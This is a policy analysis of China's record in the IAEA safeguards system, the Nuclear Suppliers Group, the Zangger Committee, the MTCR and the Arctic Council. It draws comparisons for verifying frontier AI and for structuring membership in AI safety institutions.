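The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol as a model text in 1997 in response to failures in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, among other things. Inspectors gain "complementary access", the right to visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, often at a day's notice, and to take samples there. Even a few grains of enriched uranium on a cotton swab can reveal work done years earlier.

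By June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force. When a state has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, the IAEA can try to establish that all of the state's nuclear material, declared or not, is in peaceful use. JAEA's table shows that the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 of 137 such states in 2024. Its assessment of 61 others was unfinished, so accepting more inspection does not automatically lead to that conclusion.

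### China has the seat first and the obligations later

China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 and has been on its Board ever since, according to the agency's *Country Factsheets*. When it joined, it had no safeguards agreement and was outside the NPT. The next year a Chinese delegate told the General Conference that China would open some civilian installations to inspection "at an appropriate time", without naming any. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that the delegates were surprised.

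China's voluntary-offer agreement took effect on 18 September 1989. It joined the NPT in 1992 and tightened its nuclear export rules later in the decade. China signed an Additional Protocol on 31 December 1998 and brought it into force on 28 March 2002, before any of the other four nuclear-weapon states.

In 2004 the Chinese government said it had offered nine facilities for safeguards. In 2022 the IAEA had two under safeguards, one power reactor and one enrichment plant. China was operating 59 power reactors by July 2025, up from 32 in 2016, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA does full-scope review of China's nuclear facilities* (2025).

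The low number of inspected sites in China is partly the IAEA's doing, because the agency chooses which eligible sites to inspect. In 2022 only one American facility was under safeguards, although the United States makes all its civilian facilities eligible. The length of the list a state offers and the terms of its Additional Protocol are better measures of its openness, and China has conceded less than the United States on both. The duties under these protocols can differ greatly between states. The American protocol provides for complementary access much as an ordinary state's does, and the United States has hosted such a visit. France and the United Kingdom accept a limited version. China's protocol, like Russia's, requires it to supply information but gives inspectors no complementary access.

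Conditionality cannot explain what China did accept, because China already had its seat. Socialisation is a possible explanation, since Chinese officials spent years on a Board whose other members took safeguards for granted. Trade is another, since China wanted foreign reactors in the 1980s and suppliers wanted assurance about where their technology would end up. China signed a nuclear trade agreement with the United States in July 1985, two months before the surprise announcement in Vienna. Both influences favoured acceptance, and the timing isn't enough to tell their effects apart.

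The voluntary offer also revealed little about China's intentions. A government that writes its own list and may withdraw material from it bears hardly any burden, so under the screening model, both sincere and insincere states would sign. Other governments learned that one enrichment plant was in peaceful use, but nothing about the size of China's arsenal, which the agreement was never meant to cover.

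China has been more open about nuclear accidents than about nuclear weapons. In 2025 it hosted a 12-day IAEA mission to review its nuclear safety, the first in almost a decade. ExchangeMonitor described the mission as covering all of China's facilities and its safety framework, though it cannot have examined 59 reactors closely in that time. The contrast suggests that China may accept foreign advice on preventing AI accidents even where it would refuse foreign checks on its military AI capability.

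### Iran goes up and down

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974. It signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003, after its concealed enrichment work was exposed, but never ratified it. Iran has twice applied the protocol provisionally and then stopped.

| Period | Additional Protocol | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Applied provisionally | Iran stops when the Board reports it to the Security Council |
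| February 2006 to January 2016 | Not applied | Enrichment expands and the Security Council imposes sanctions |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Applied provisionally | A nuclear deal with six powers is in force; the United States leaves it in 2018 |
| Since February 2021 | Not applied | Inspectors lose access to centrifuge workshops; Iran enriches uranium to 60% |

While the protocol applied, inspectors could use it to seek access to undeclared locations. In August 2020, after months of refusal, Iran agreed to let them into two. Crisis Group recorded that inspectors took samples at one and were due to visit the other in September. They have had no such access since February 2021.

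Iran stopped applying the protocol both times in retaliation, first for the Board's decision and then for renewed American sanctions. Because its commitment was provisional, Iran could drop it without leaving any treaty. Insisting on ratification might have prevented that, but it might also have left the IAEA with no protocol and no extra access in either period. The IAEA probably did better to accept seven years of interrupted access than to hold out for a permanent commitment.

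The ordinary inspections then broke down too. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its comprehensive agreement over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that before the attacks the agency estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. A year later the agency could not tell where any of it was.

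Hoping that Iran would relent, the Board waited over a year to refer the breach, which it was required to report, to the Security Council. The UK government, speaking also for France, Germany and the United States, argued in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that this patience had achieved nothing. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). China, Russia and Niger voted against. China and Russia had voted to report Iran in 2006, so two more decades on the Board did not bring them closer to the Western position, although the bombing had changed the case. Li (2025) had given China's view, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)*, that the Israeli and American attacks caused the reversal.

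China could not protect Iran on the Board, which decides such matters by majority, but China and Russia can veto any new sanctions at the Security Council. The FATF plenary works by consensus, which makes it much easier for a few members to shield a partner there than on the Board.

By late 2026 inspectors had visited only one Iranian site since the June 2025 war, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran said in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack (Liechtenstein). Iran's parliament was debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, 2026, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*). At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Reuters).

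Iran has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it knows confidential. The complaint is partly an excuse for keeping inspectors out, but any government that shows inspectors its sensitive sites has to consider who else might learn where they are. Iran's rivals bombed sites that were under safeguards. A Chinese official deciding whether to give foreigners the address of every large data centre would have reason to consider the same risk.

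### North Korea leaves and South Africa returns

North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and the NPT in 1985, but its comprehensive agreement took effect only in 1992. Inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council. In June 1994 the Board cut off most technical assistance, and North Korea left the agency within days.

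Inspectors nonetheless stayed in the country for another eight years. Under a deal with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and it let the IAEA monitor the freeze. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, after the deal collapsed, and tested a bomb in 2006. The American deal had kept the inspectors there, since North Korea had given up its IAEA membership and the assistance that came with it.

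South Africa, a founding member of the IAEA, lost status without leaving. It had held a Board seat as the most advanced nuclear country in Africa, but in 1977 the Board gave that seat to Egypt in protest at apartheid. Two years later the General Conference rejected the South African delegation's credentials. Over the following decade South Africa built six nuclear weapons. Losing the seat evidently did not restrain it, and nobody had made the seat's return depend on its nuclear conduct.

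South Africa's government dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, as the war in Angola and white rule were ending. It joined the NPT in 1991, signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and in 1993 disclosed what it had built. It then gave inspectors records and access well beyond what the agreement required, and they found no sign that material was missing. South Africa was back on the Board by the mid-1990s, but by then it was also a democracy, so its return does not show how far disarmament alone would have restored its standing.

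South Africa is the best example here of a requirement that is easier for an honest state to meet than for a dishonest one. Its government could easily open every site because it had nothing left to hide, while North Korea refused to open two. Other governments could believe South Africa because of what it let inspectors see, though inspection was not why it disarmed.

### Does technical assistance restrain weapons programmes?

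The IAEA also rewards participation through its technical cooperation programme, which sends members experts, equipment and training for anything from cancer treatment to uranium mining. The Vienna Group of Ten, a set of mostly Western governments, counted 146 member states that had taken part. Countries receive peaceful technology in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons, but there is a risk that some of the technology helps them to build such weapons.

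*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, tested whether states that receive IAEA assistance are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. It compared countries year by year from 1972, separating assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as work on uranium and reactor fuel, from the rest. States that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and the relationship was statistically significant and large enough to matter. Brown and Kaplow argue that such help lowers the cost of a weapons programme, while the IAEA has little ability to tell which recipients intend to start one.

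Matthew Fuhrmann had found a similar pattern in help between individual countries. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Recipients were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially when they also faced military threats.

There are two main objections to these findings. First, a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle help, so the desire for weapons may cause the assistance. Statistical controls for a country's wealth and enemies only partly address this, because the data do not include secret intentions. Second, only about a dozen states have sought nuclear weapons since 1972, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

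Other researchers have disputed how far the danger extends. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig emphasized sensitive assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design, which few civilian projects involve. Nicholas Miller went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes add technical capacity, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, because the country relies on foreign fuel and parts.

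Miller studied energy programmes, while Brown and Kaplow studied IAEA projects, so both findings could be right. Suppliers have leverage over a state whose power stations run on imported fuel, but they have less if its laboratories learn to process fuel. The NPT itself may restrain states. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for how willing each state was to join treaties in general.

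For an AI institution, the kind of help matters more than the average effect of help. Advice on setting up an incident database resembles the IAEA's work on cancer treatment, while sharing elicitation techniques, which can help a rival build stronger models, is closer to help with the nuclear fuel cycle.

### What makes nuclear material easier to inspect than AI

Nuclear inspection relies on the physical properties of nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, so a missing kilogram shows up as a discrepancy in the accounts. The IAEA uses thresholds for the approximate amount of material from which someone could make a bomb, such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Enrichment plants and reactors are large and immobile, and they release particles that inspectors can detect.

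For each country, IAEA staff work out the possible routes to a bomb and how long each would take. They call a route near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes between two and five years, and long term if it takes more than five. Inspectors visit more often when the route is shorter or the material is more sensitive, so that they can notice a diversion while governments still have time to react.

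| Condition | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something to count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips and electricity, but no equivalent for a finished model |
| Copying | Impossible | Quick and cheap, and the original stays in place |
| Location | Few large, fixed plants | Large data centres for training; almost anywhere for storage |
| Physical traces | Particles that last for years | Heat and power use during training, little afterwards |
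| Threshold of danger | Set by physics, with agreed quantities | Depends on tests, and on who runs them |

The most serious difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Confirming that a nuclear stockpile is all there has no AI equivalent, because an inspector who finds the declared copy of a model in its proper place learns nothing about other copies.

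Computing hardware is the part of AI most like nuclear material. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use enough power to be hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and check the totals against sales records, much as they check uranium stocks against accounting records. They would then know roughly how large a model a country could train, but not what its models can do or whether developers have tested them. The same chips also run existing models for customers, so finding them proves less than finding highly enriched uranium does.

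Inspectors can weigh nuclear material without learning how to build a better centrifuge, but finding out what an AI model can do requires testing it, and a tester with deep access may learn how its developer made it. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem at enrichment plants, where operators restrict inspectors' view of the machines. The IAEA has decades of practice in checking material without learning designs, while AI inspectors have no comparable practice yet.

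AI also lacks a treaty that defines what inspectors should look for. The NPT prohibits most of its members from making nuclear weapons, and comprehensive safeguards exist to verify that they don't. No treaty prohibits states from training frontier models. The United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI safety, are in a similar position to the nuclear-weapon states, which already have the weapons the rules are meant to control and let inspectors see only what they choose to offer.

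## Nuclear and missile export control groups: China admitted to one and refused by another

China belongs to two groups of exporting countries that coordinate controls on nuclear goods, but the equivalent group for missiles has never admitted it. This makes it possible to compare how the same government behaves inside one institution and outside another.

The Zangger Committee, formed in 1971, keeps a list of nuclear goods that members export only if IAEA safeguards will cover them in the buyer's country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is stricter. Its members also control dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, and except when selling to the five recognised nuclear powers, they supply reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) mainly covers missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms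 for at least 300 kilometres, along with the parts and know-how to make them. All three groups are voluntary and decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

China joined the Zangger Committee on 16 October 1997, according to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), a history from the US Congress's research service. It applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in January 2004, according to *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Wolf, 2004), the testimony of the American official then responsible for nonproliferation. Kan dates the application to May, which is probably a mistake. The NSG accepted China at its Gothenburg plenary on 28 May 2004, according to a China Daily report from that day (*China joins Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2004), although China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the date as June.

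China also applied to the MTCR in 2004. The members met in Seoul that October but could not agree to admit China. Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004) quotes an American official as saying, "They're not there yet." SpaceNews reported that the members avoided the subject at their next plenary, in 2005. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page last updated in April 2026, still lists the application as under review.

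### Following the rules from outside

A country can apply a group's guidelines without joining it, by putting the group's control list into its own law and refusing the exports that members would refuse. It then has many of a member's duties but no vote on changes to the list and no regular access to what members tell each other about suspicious buyers.

The MTCR formally recognises some non-members as "unilateral adherents". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* explains that these countries commit themselves to the guidelines, the annex that lists the controlled goods, and any later changes to either. NTI counts four: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia.

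China is not on that list. It made its promises to the United States instead, tentatively in 1991 and 1992 and then in a joint statement in October 1994, but their scope was unclear. According to a Senate committee report that Kan cites, the State Department told Congress that China had agreed to the MTCR's guidelines but not to its annex, which lists the controlled goods. A promise to control missile technology is much weaker if the two sides haven't agreed which goods it covers.

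### A control list copied down to the indentations

In the early 1980s China sold nuclear materials without safeguards, "mainly to earn hard currency", according to a 1983 American intelligence estimate that the Congressional Research Service quotes in *China: Nuclear and Missile Proliferation* (2026). China also helped Pakistan build a bomb. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, said that in 1982 China supplied 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, and the blueprint of a weapon it had already tested.

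The main change came in 1997, when China's 1985 nuclear trade agreement with the United States was still dormant because no president had given Congress the assurances needed to activate it. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a thesis based partly on interviews with officials in both countries, lists four conditions that American negotiators set for activating the agreement. China had to stop helping Pakistani facilities that lacked safeguards, join a multilateral export control group, build a working system of export controls, and curtail nuclear cooperation with Iran.

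China agreed to all four. In September 1997 it issued its first public regulations on nuclear exports, which required licences, set penalties and covered the same goods as the NSG's list. It also cancelled sales of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant to Iran, although neither sale would have broken the NPT.

China did not issue its controls on dual-use goods until June 1998. Wolf recounts that Dick Stratford, one of the American negotiators, asked why China would draw up its own list when the IAEA had already published the NSG's in Chinese. The Chinese side answered that it could not slavishly copy others. When China's list appeared, its entries matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations".

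The NSG's standards therefore entered Chinese law six years before China joined. The matching text is better evidence of outside influence than timing would be, because officials drafting a list for purely domestic reasons would be unlikely to copy the NSG's layout. It also shows the value of publishing a standard in a form outsiders can adopt. AI safety institutes could publish their test methods in Chinese without settling China's status in the Network.

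The United States offered China a choice between joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Zangger Committee. China was then building a power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, a country that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. China chose the Zangger Committee because the NSG's rules prohibited new sales to such countries and the committee's did not.

China did not publish missile export rules until 25 August 2002, with a control list modelled on the MTCR's. In May 2004 its commerce ministry fined two companies for breaking the rules, the first time China had publicly punished firms for export control violations, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

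### Missile parts after the promises

China sold M-11 ballistic missiles to Pakistan in 1992. After its 1994 promise, Americans found no evidence that it had sold complete missiles of that class again, according to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*. But Chinese firms kept supplying parts and expertise, which are harder to detect and can enable the buyer to build its own missiles.

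In November 2000 China said it had no intention of helping any country develop missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Early the next year a Chinese company reportedly sent 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan. Chinese negotiators first denied the report and then argued, Medeiros writes, that the promise did not apply to contracts signed before it. In September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on the company, China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation, and stopped licensing satellite exports to China.

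The United States imposed further sanctions in the weeks before the 2004 Seoul meeting, penalising eight Chinese companies, one of them explicitly for missile proliferation. According to Kan, the Obama administration sanctioned entities in China over weapons proliferation 18 times between 2009 and 2014.

American officials now say that the Chinese government itself no longer transfers complete missile systems or nuclear technology for weapons. However, the Congressional Research Service's 2026 report lists repeated sanctions between 2023 and 2025 on Chinese companies and individuals that supplied missile programmes in Iran and Pakistan. In April 2026 the State Department said that entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic missile equipment and technology.

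It is unclear how much of this trade Beijing could stop. China has thousands of exporters, and many of the goods have ordinary industrial uses. But the government has had a licensing law since 2002 and has received American complaints about specific firms for even longer. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that when a government fails to prioritize the problem for 20 years, "over time it becomes a choice". AI rules would raise the same difficulty, because companies build China's frontier models and a foreign ministry promise would not show what those companies do.

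### The reactors at Chashma

China's membership of the NSG did not end its nuclear trade with Pakistan. In 2002 and 2003, Chinese officials had asked how the group treated contracts signed before a country joined. Wolf took this as a sign that China was serious about membership. In hindsight, it also showed that China hoped to keep its trade with Pakistan. On 5 May 2004, three weeks before its admission, China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma, and the NSG allowed the deal under the exception for existing contracts.

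At a hearing that month, recorded in the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004), Representative Tom Lantos warned that China might later justify further sales as "follow on contracts". He wanted the exact scope of the Pakistani deal in writing before China joined. Wolf told the committee he did not expect China to cause trouble over its nuclear supply relationships.

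In October 2008 China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma. An analyst for the Carnegie Endowment (2011) found what appeared to be the first official Chinese confirmation of the deal in a list of projects at an industry exhibition. China's foreign ministry said in 2010 that the reactors were based on a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. Rediff (2016) reports that Thomas Countryman, an American official, told the Senate in 2015 that the NSG had not agreed to exempt any additional reactors. By then China had also promised two reactors in Karachi, with a loan of $6.5 billion, and it later agreed to build a fifth at Chashma. The United States accepts only the first two Chashma reactors as consistent with China's commitments.

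The Chinese government defended supplying both the reactors and the missile parts by arguing that an earlier commitment to the buyer took precedence over a later one to restrict exports. An exception for existing contracts is reasonable, since few countries would join a group that made them break their contracts. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group made a mistake by admitting China without a closed list of the contracts that qualified.

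The other members had also weakened their own case. In 2008, at American urging, the NSG exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that lack full safeguards, although India, like Pakistan, is outside the NPT. The Obama administration told Congress in a 2015 assessment, quoted by Rediff, that China and Pakistan had agreed on the new reactors in response to the American deal with India. The reactors are also under IAEA safeguards, which makes them far less dangerous than the bomb material and blueprint of 1982.

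Admission did bring one clear change in Chinese law. China's 2021 white paper on export controls, published by China Daily, says that after joining the NSG, China made comprehensive safeguards in the importing country a precondition for exporting nuclear materials. China had promised this change in its application, and the Zangger Committee had never required it. The sales to Pakistan show that the government was still willing to depart from the requirement for a close partner.

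### Why China changed its rules

Most of China's commitments came out of bargains with the United States, as Medeiros, Kan and The National Interest record.

| Date | What China agreed to | What the United States did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1994 | No sales of complete missiles in the MTCR's most restricted class | Ended sanctions over the M-11 missiles |
| May 1996 | No help to nuclear facilities without safeguards | Had withheld export loans for over three months, after a Chinese firm sold enrichment parts to Pakistan |
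| September–October 1997 | Nuclear export regulations, Zangger membership, no new nuclear projects with Iran | Agreed to activate the 1985 nuclear agreement |
| November 2000 | No help with nuclear-capable missiles, and a promise to publish export rules | Waived sanctions and offered talks on satellite launches |
| August 2002 | Published missile export rules | Kept the 2001 sanctions in place before an October summit |

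Evan Medeiros concluded that American incentives and penalties had played a large and lasting part in the change. His later book, *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), made the same argument, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary. In most cases, he argued, American pressure sped up or widened a change already under way in China. It less often produced a change that China was resisting, and the commitments China made in those cases proved the least reliable.

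China's interests help explain which promises lasted. By the 1990s, many Chinese officials had come to believe that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened China too. Few thought the same of missiles, and the MTCR was not backed by a treaty comparable to the NPT. Chinese officials also asked why they should limit missile sales while the United States sold arms to Taiwan. China cared about its image as well. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, attribute China's 1996 signature of the nuclear test ban treaty largely to international pressure, including from developing countries whose good opinion it wanted.

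The sanctions were often weaker than they looked. In 2003 the United States penalised NORINCO, a large defence company, but waived for a year an import ban that could have affected $12 billion of Chinese goods (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Zaborsky pointed out in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that many of the other sanctioned firms did no business with Americans anyway. The threat of larger sanctions, or the prospect of a successful summit, probably influenced Chinese leaders more than the penalties on particular companies.

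The hope of membership explains less of why China adopted export controls. In 1997 China chose not to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, even though it was copying the group's control list, and it issued its missile rules two years before it applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime. Membership may have mattered more in 2003 and 2004, when China published a white paper on nonproliferation, agreed with the United States on controls over re-exported nuclear technology, and announced its first fines for export control violations. Zaborsky thought China also hoped that membership would let it resume launching American satellites and join the International Space Station project, so even then membership was partly a means to other benefits.

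Medeiros found that many Chinese officials came to see the missile promises they made in such bargains as favours to the United States, which they could withdraw when relations soured. Chinese firms increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme from late 1998, as Beijing grew alarmed by American missile defence plans and India's nuclear tests. If China accepted AI safety rules only in exchange for access to American chips, it might comply only while it had that access.

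### What refusal cost

China's record on nuclear exports is better than its record on missile exports, but membership can't explain much of the difference, which already existed in 2001, before China applied to either the NSG or the MTCR. Members admitted China to the group where its conduct had already improved most and refused it where doubts were greatest, so this comparison has the same selection problem.

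Zaborsky warned that exclusion from the MTCR would encourage China to go on selling missile technology. Those sales did continue, but Chinese sales to Pakistan's nuclear programme also continued after China joined the NSG. In March 2025 the US government restricted exports to another China-based company for contributing to unsafeguarded nuclear activities in Pakistan. China did not repeal its 2002 missile rules in response to the MTCR's refusal, and it held five rounds of dialogue with the group.

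The refusal did waste some influence over China. The MTCR's entry criteria were informal, and Zaborsky described admission as a matter of political and commercial bargaining, so China had no published list of steps to membership. Its application has been under review for more than twenty years, and the prospect of joining can hardly serve as an incentive now. China has meanwhile taken its case to the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted, for the third time, a Chinese-sponsored resolution urging countries to lift "undue restrictions" on technology for developing countries. Exclusion from the MTCR may have contributed to that campaign, but China pursued it while it was a member of the NSG.

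### India and the power to block

Henry Hyde, who chaired the 2004 hearing, asked how China's admission might hinder the NSG's work. Wolf replied that in seven years as a member, China had not obstructed the Zangger Committee's work. This was weak evidence, because the committee had seldom faced a decision that China badly wanted to prevent.

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, with American support. China objected that India had not joined the NPT, which China regarded as the cornerstone of NSG membership, as India TV reported. The NSG did not admit India at its plenary that June. Within days India joined the MTCR, and over the next two years it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials. China had no vote in any of those three groups.

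This pattern suggests that China's vote mattered but was not the only obstacle. The NPT is more relevant to nuclear trade than to the other groups' work, and several other NSG members also had doubts about admitting a country outside the treaty. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024) describes China's role as promoting "serious discussions" about participation. China also let the exemption for India pass in 2008, when few others were still resisting, so it does not use its vote at every opportunity.

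Democracies also use the power to block. According to the Arms Control Association, the NSG meeting that admitted China failed to agree on an American proposal to restrict nuclear exports to countries that had accepted the Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil were among the countries with reservations. Russia's hesitation over the applications of Estonia and Lithuania had delayed the European Union countries' answer on China's application.

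The MTCR kept more freedom to act by leaving China out. It could admit India and add goods to its control list, such as precision ball bearings for missile engines in 2004, without China's consent. But it had no status between following the rules with no say in them and full membership with the power to block decisions. An intermediate status could have given China a say in the control list without a vote on new members. An AI institution that wants such a status would have to create it before admitting China as a full member, because under a consensus rule China could block any later attempt to limit its vote.

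## The Arctic Council: permanent observers who cannot become members

China became a member of the FATF after a little over two years as an observer. It has been an observer at the Arctic Council since 2013 but cannot become a member, because only the eight countries with territory in the Arctic can be members: Canada, Denmark (which includes Greenland), Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States.

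These countries founded the Council in 1996 to cooperate on environmental protection and sustainable development. Its founding text, the Ottawa Declaration, excludes military security from the Council's work. The Council cannot make binding rules, but its members have used it to negotiate three treaties among themselves, on search and rescue, oil spills and scientific cooperation. Six working groups of experts do most of the practical work, such as measuring pollutants and tracking ships. Before 2022, diplomats called Senior Arctic Officials met two or three times a year to oversee the groups, and ministers met every two years.

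### A seat beside the main table

| Status | Who holds it | In meetings | In decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member | The eight Arctic states | Sit at the main table and speak first | Decide by consensus, so each can block |
| Permanent participant | Six organisations of Arctic Indigenous peoples | Sit at the main table and speak before observers | No vote, but members must consult them fully |
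| Observer | 38 outside states and organisations (2024) | Sit nearby and speak last, if the chair allows it | None |

The permanent participants include the Inuit Circumpolar Council and the Saami Council. Both have a stronger position in the Arctic Council than the Chinese government does.

Until 2013 outsiders could also come as ad hoc observers, by invitation to particular meetings. As the ice melted and more countries asked to take part, ministers meeting in Nuuk, Greenland, agreed in 2011 on criteria for choosing observers. The rules of procedure, which the Arctic Council (2013) revised two years later, repeat them in an annex. Members consider how far an applicant:

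- supports the Council's objectives
- recognises the Arctic states' sovereignty, sovereign rights and jurisdiction in the region
- recognises that existing law, notably the law of the sea, governs the Arctic Ocean
- respects the culture and interests of Indigenous peoples and other residents
- is willing and able to help fund Indigenous organisations' work
- has relevant interests and expertise
- can support the Council in practice, for instance by raising Arctic concerns in global bodies.

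None of these criteria concerns how an applicant governs itself. The fourth comes closest to a values test, but it covers the treatment of people in the Arctic, and China accepted it along with the rest. Recognising the Arctic states' sovereignty also required little of China, which had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996 and so had already accepted a treaty setting out the rights of coastal states. In terms of the screening model, China would have agreed whether or not it was sincere.

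Under the Arctic Council's manual for its working groups and other subsidiary bodies, observers receive meeting documents except those marked as restricted, and they may submit papers of their own. They can propose a project only through a member or a permanent participant. All the observers together, including China and Japan, may not put more money into a project than the Arctic states do unless the Senior Arctic Officials agree. An AI institution that accepted Chinese funding could copy this limit, which makes it harder for a rich outsider to buy control of the agenda.

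A single member can stop an observer's plans. In 2025 Russia blocked a Dutch proposal to host a workshop on search and rescue and disaster relief, although other members supported it (Balton and Haig 2026, *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*). One member can also, in principle, end an observer's status, which lasts only as long as the ministers agree on it by consensus. The status is therefore not permanent, though news reports often call China a "permanent observer". Every observer must update the Council on its contributions before each ministerial meeting, and every four years it must confirm its interest and undergo a review.

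These reviews have had little force. The Arctic Institute's *New Observers Queuing Up* (2015) reports that the Council had never withdrawn an observer's status. In it, the political scientist Sebastian Knecht urged the Council to start suspending observers that contributed little. Tsaritova's *Non-state observers in the Arctic Council* quotes a description of the rules as an "attempt to socialise observer behaviour through mechanisms of conditionality". This conditionality is weak because the members have no higher status to offer observers and have shown no readiness to withdraw the status they have.

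### China gets in and the European Union waits

China first attended a meeting of the Senior Arctic Officials in November 2007 (Ivanova 2026, *Actor participation in the Arctic Council, 1998–2025*). Ministers put off its application for full observer status in 2009 and again in 2011. In May 2013, at Kiruna in Sweden, they argued for hours and then admitted six states as observers: China, India, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

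Stephen and Stephen (2020), in *The Integration of Emerging Powers into Club Institutions*, found that China had mostly tried to fit in with the Council rather than threaten it, but also saw signs of power bargaining in the background. The eight members had some reason to fear that China and other large economies, if refused observer status, would take Arctic questions to a forum where the members had less control, so the written criteria were probably only part of the decision. Filimonova, Obydenkova and Vieira (2023), in *Geopolitical and Economic Interests in Environmental Governance*, likewise concluded from statistical models and case studies that acceptance might depend on members' geopolitical and economic interests.

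A dispute with one member can delay an application, as the European Union's case shows. At Kiruna the ministers received the EU's application "affirmatively" but deferred the final decision. The EU had banned the import of commercial seal products in 2009, and Canada, whose Inuit communities hunt seals, wanted that dispute settled first. Canada and the EU had resolved it by 2015, but by then the EU had imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, which gave Russia its own reason to object. The EU still has no formal observer status.

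The Council thus admitted a closed autocracy as an observer while deferring the application of the EU, a union of democracies. The deferral has made little practical difference, because the EU has attended most meetings as an ad hoc observer, though without the recognition that formal observer status brings.

### What observers do with their status

Observers often do not use the rights they have. Knecht (2017), in *The Politics of Arctic International Cooperation*, examined attendance by members, permanent participants and observers from 1998 to 2015, and found that admitting more observers did not necessarily bring more of them to meetings. Observers came most often to the ministers' and senior officials' meetings, where they could say almost nothing, and much less often to the working groups, where members wanted their help.

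Chater's *Trends Among the Arctic Council Observers, 2015-2017* found no comment from any observer in the minutes of the general plenary discussions of those years, although about 25 observers attended most meetings, with 35 to 45 representatives between them. The minutes don't record informal conversations, which may have been the main reason to attend. Some observers took part regularly. The conservation group WWF attended at least 11 of 12 meetings of the marine environment working group between 2016 and 2021, according to Tsaritova's count, so the rules alone don't explain why others stayed away.

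Ivanova has since built a larger dataset, covering 171 meetings from 1998 to 2025. It includes countries that attended before they had formal status, which Knecht's did not. Two gaps matter for judging China's participation. The dataset leaves out the wildlife working group, where Chinese bird experts made one of their clearest contributions. Where only minutes survive, Ivanova could confirm attendance only for those who spoke.

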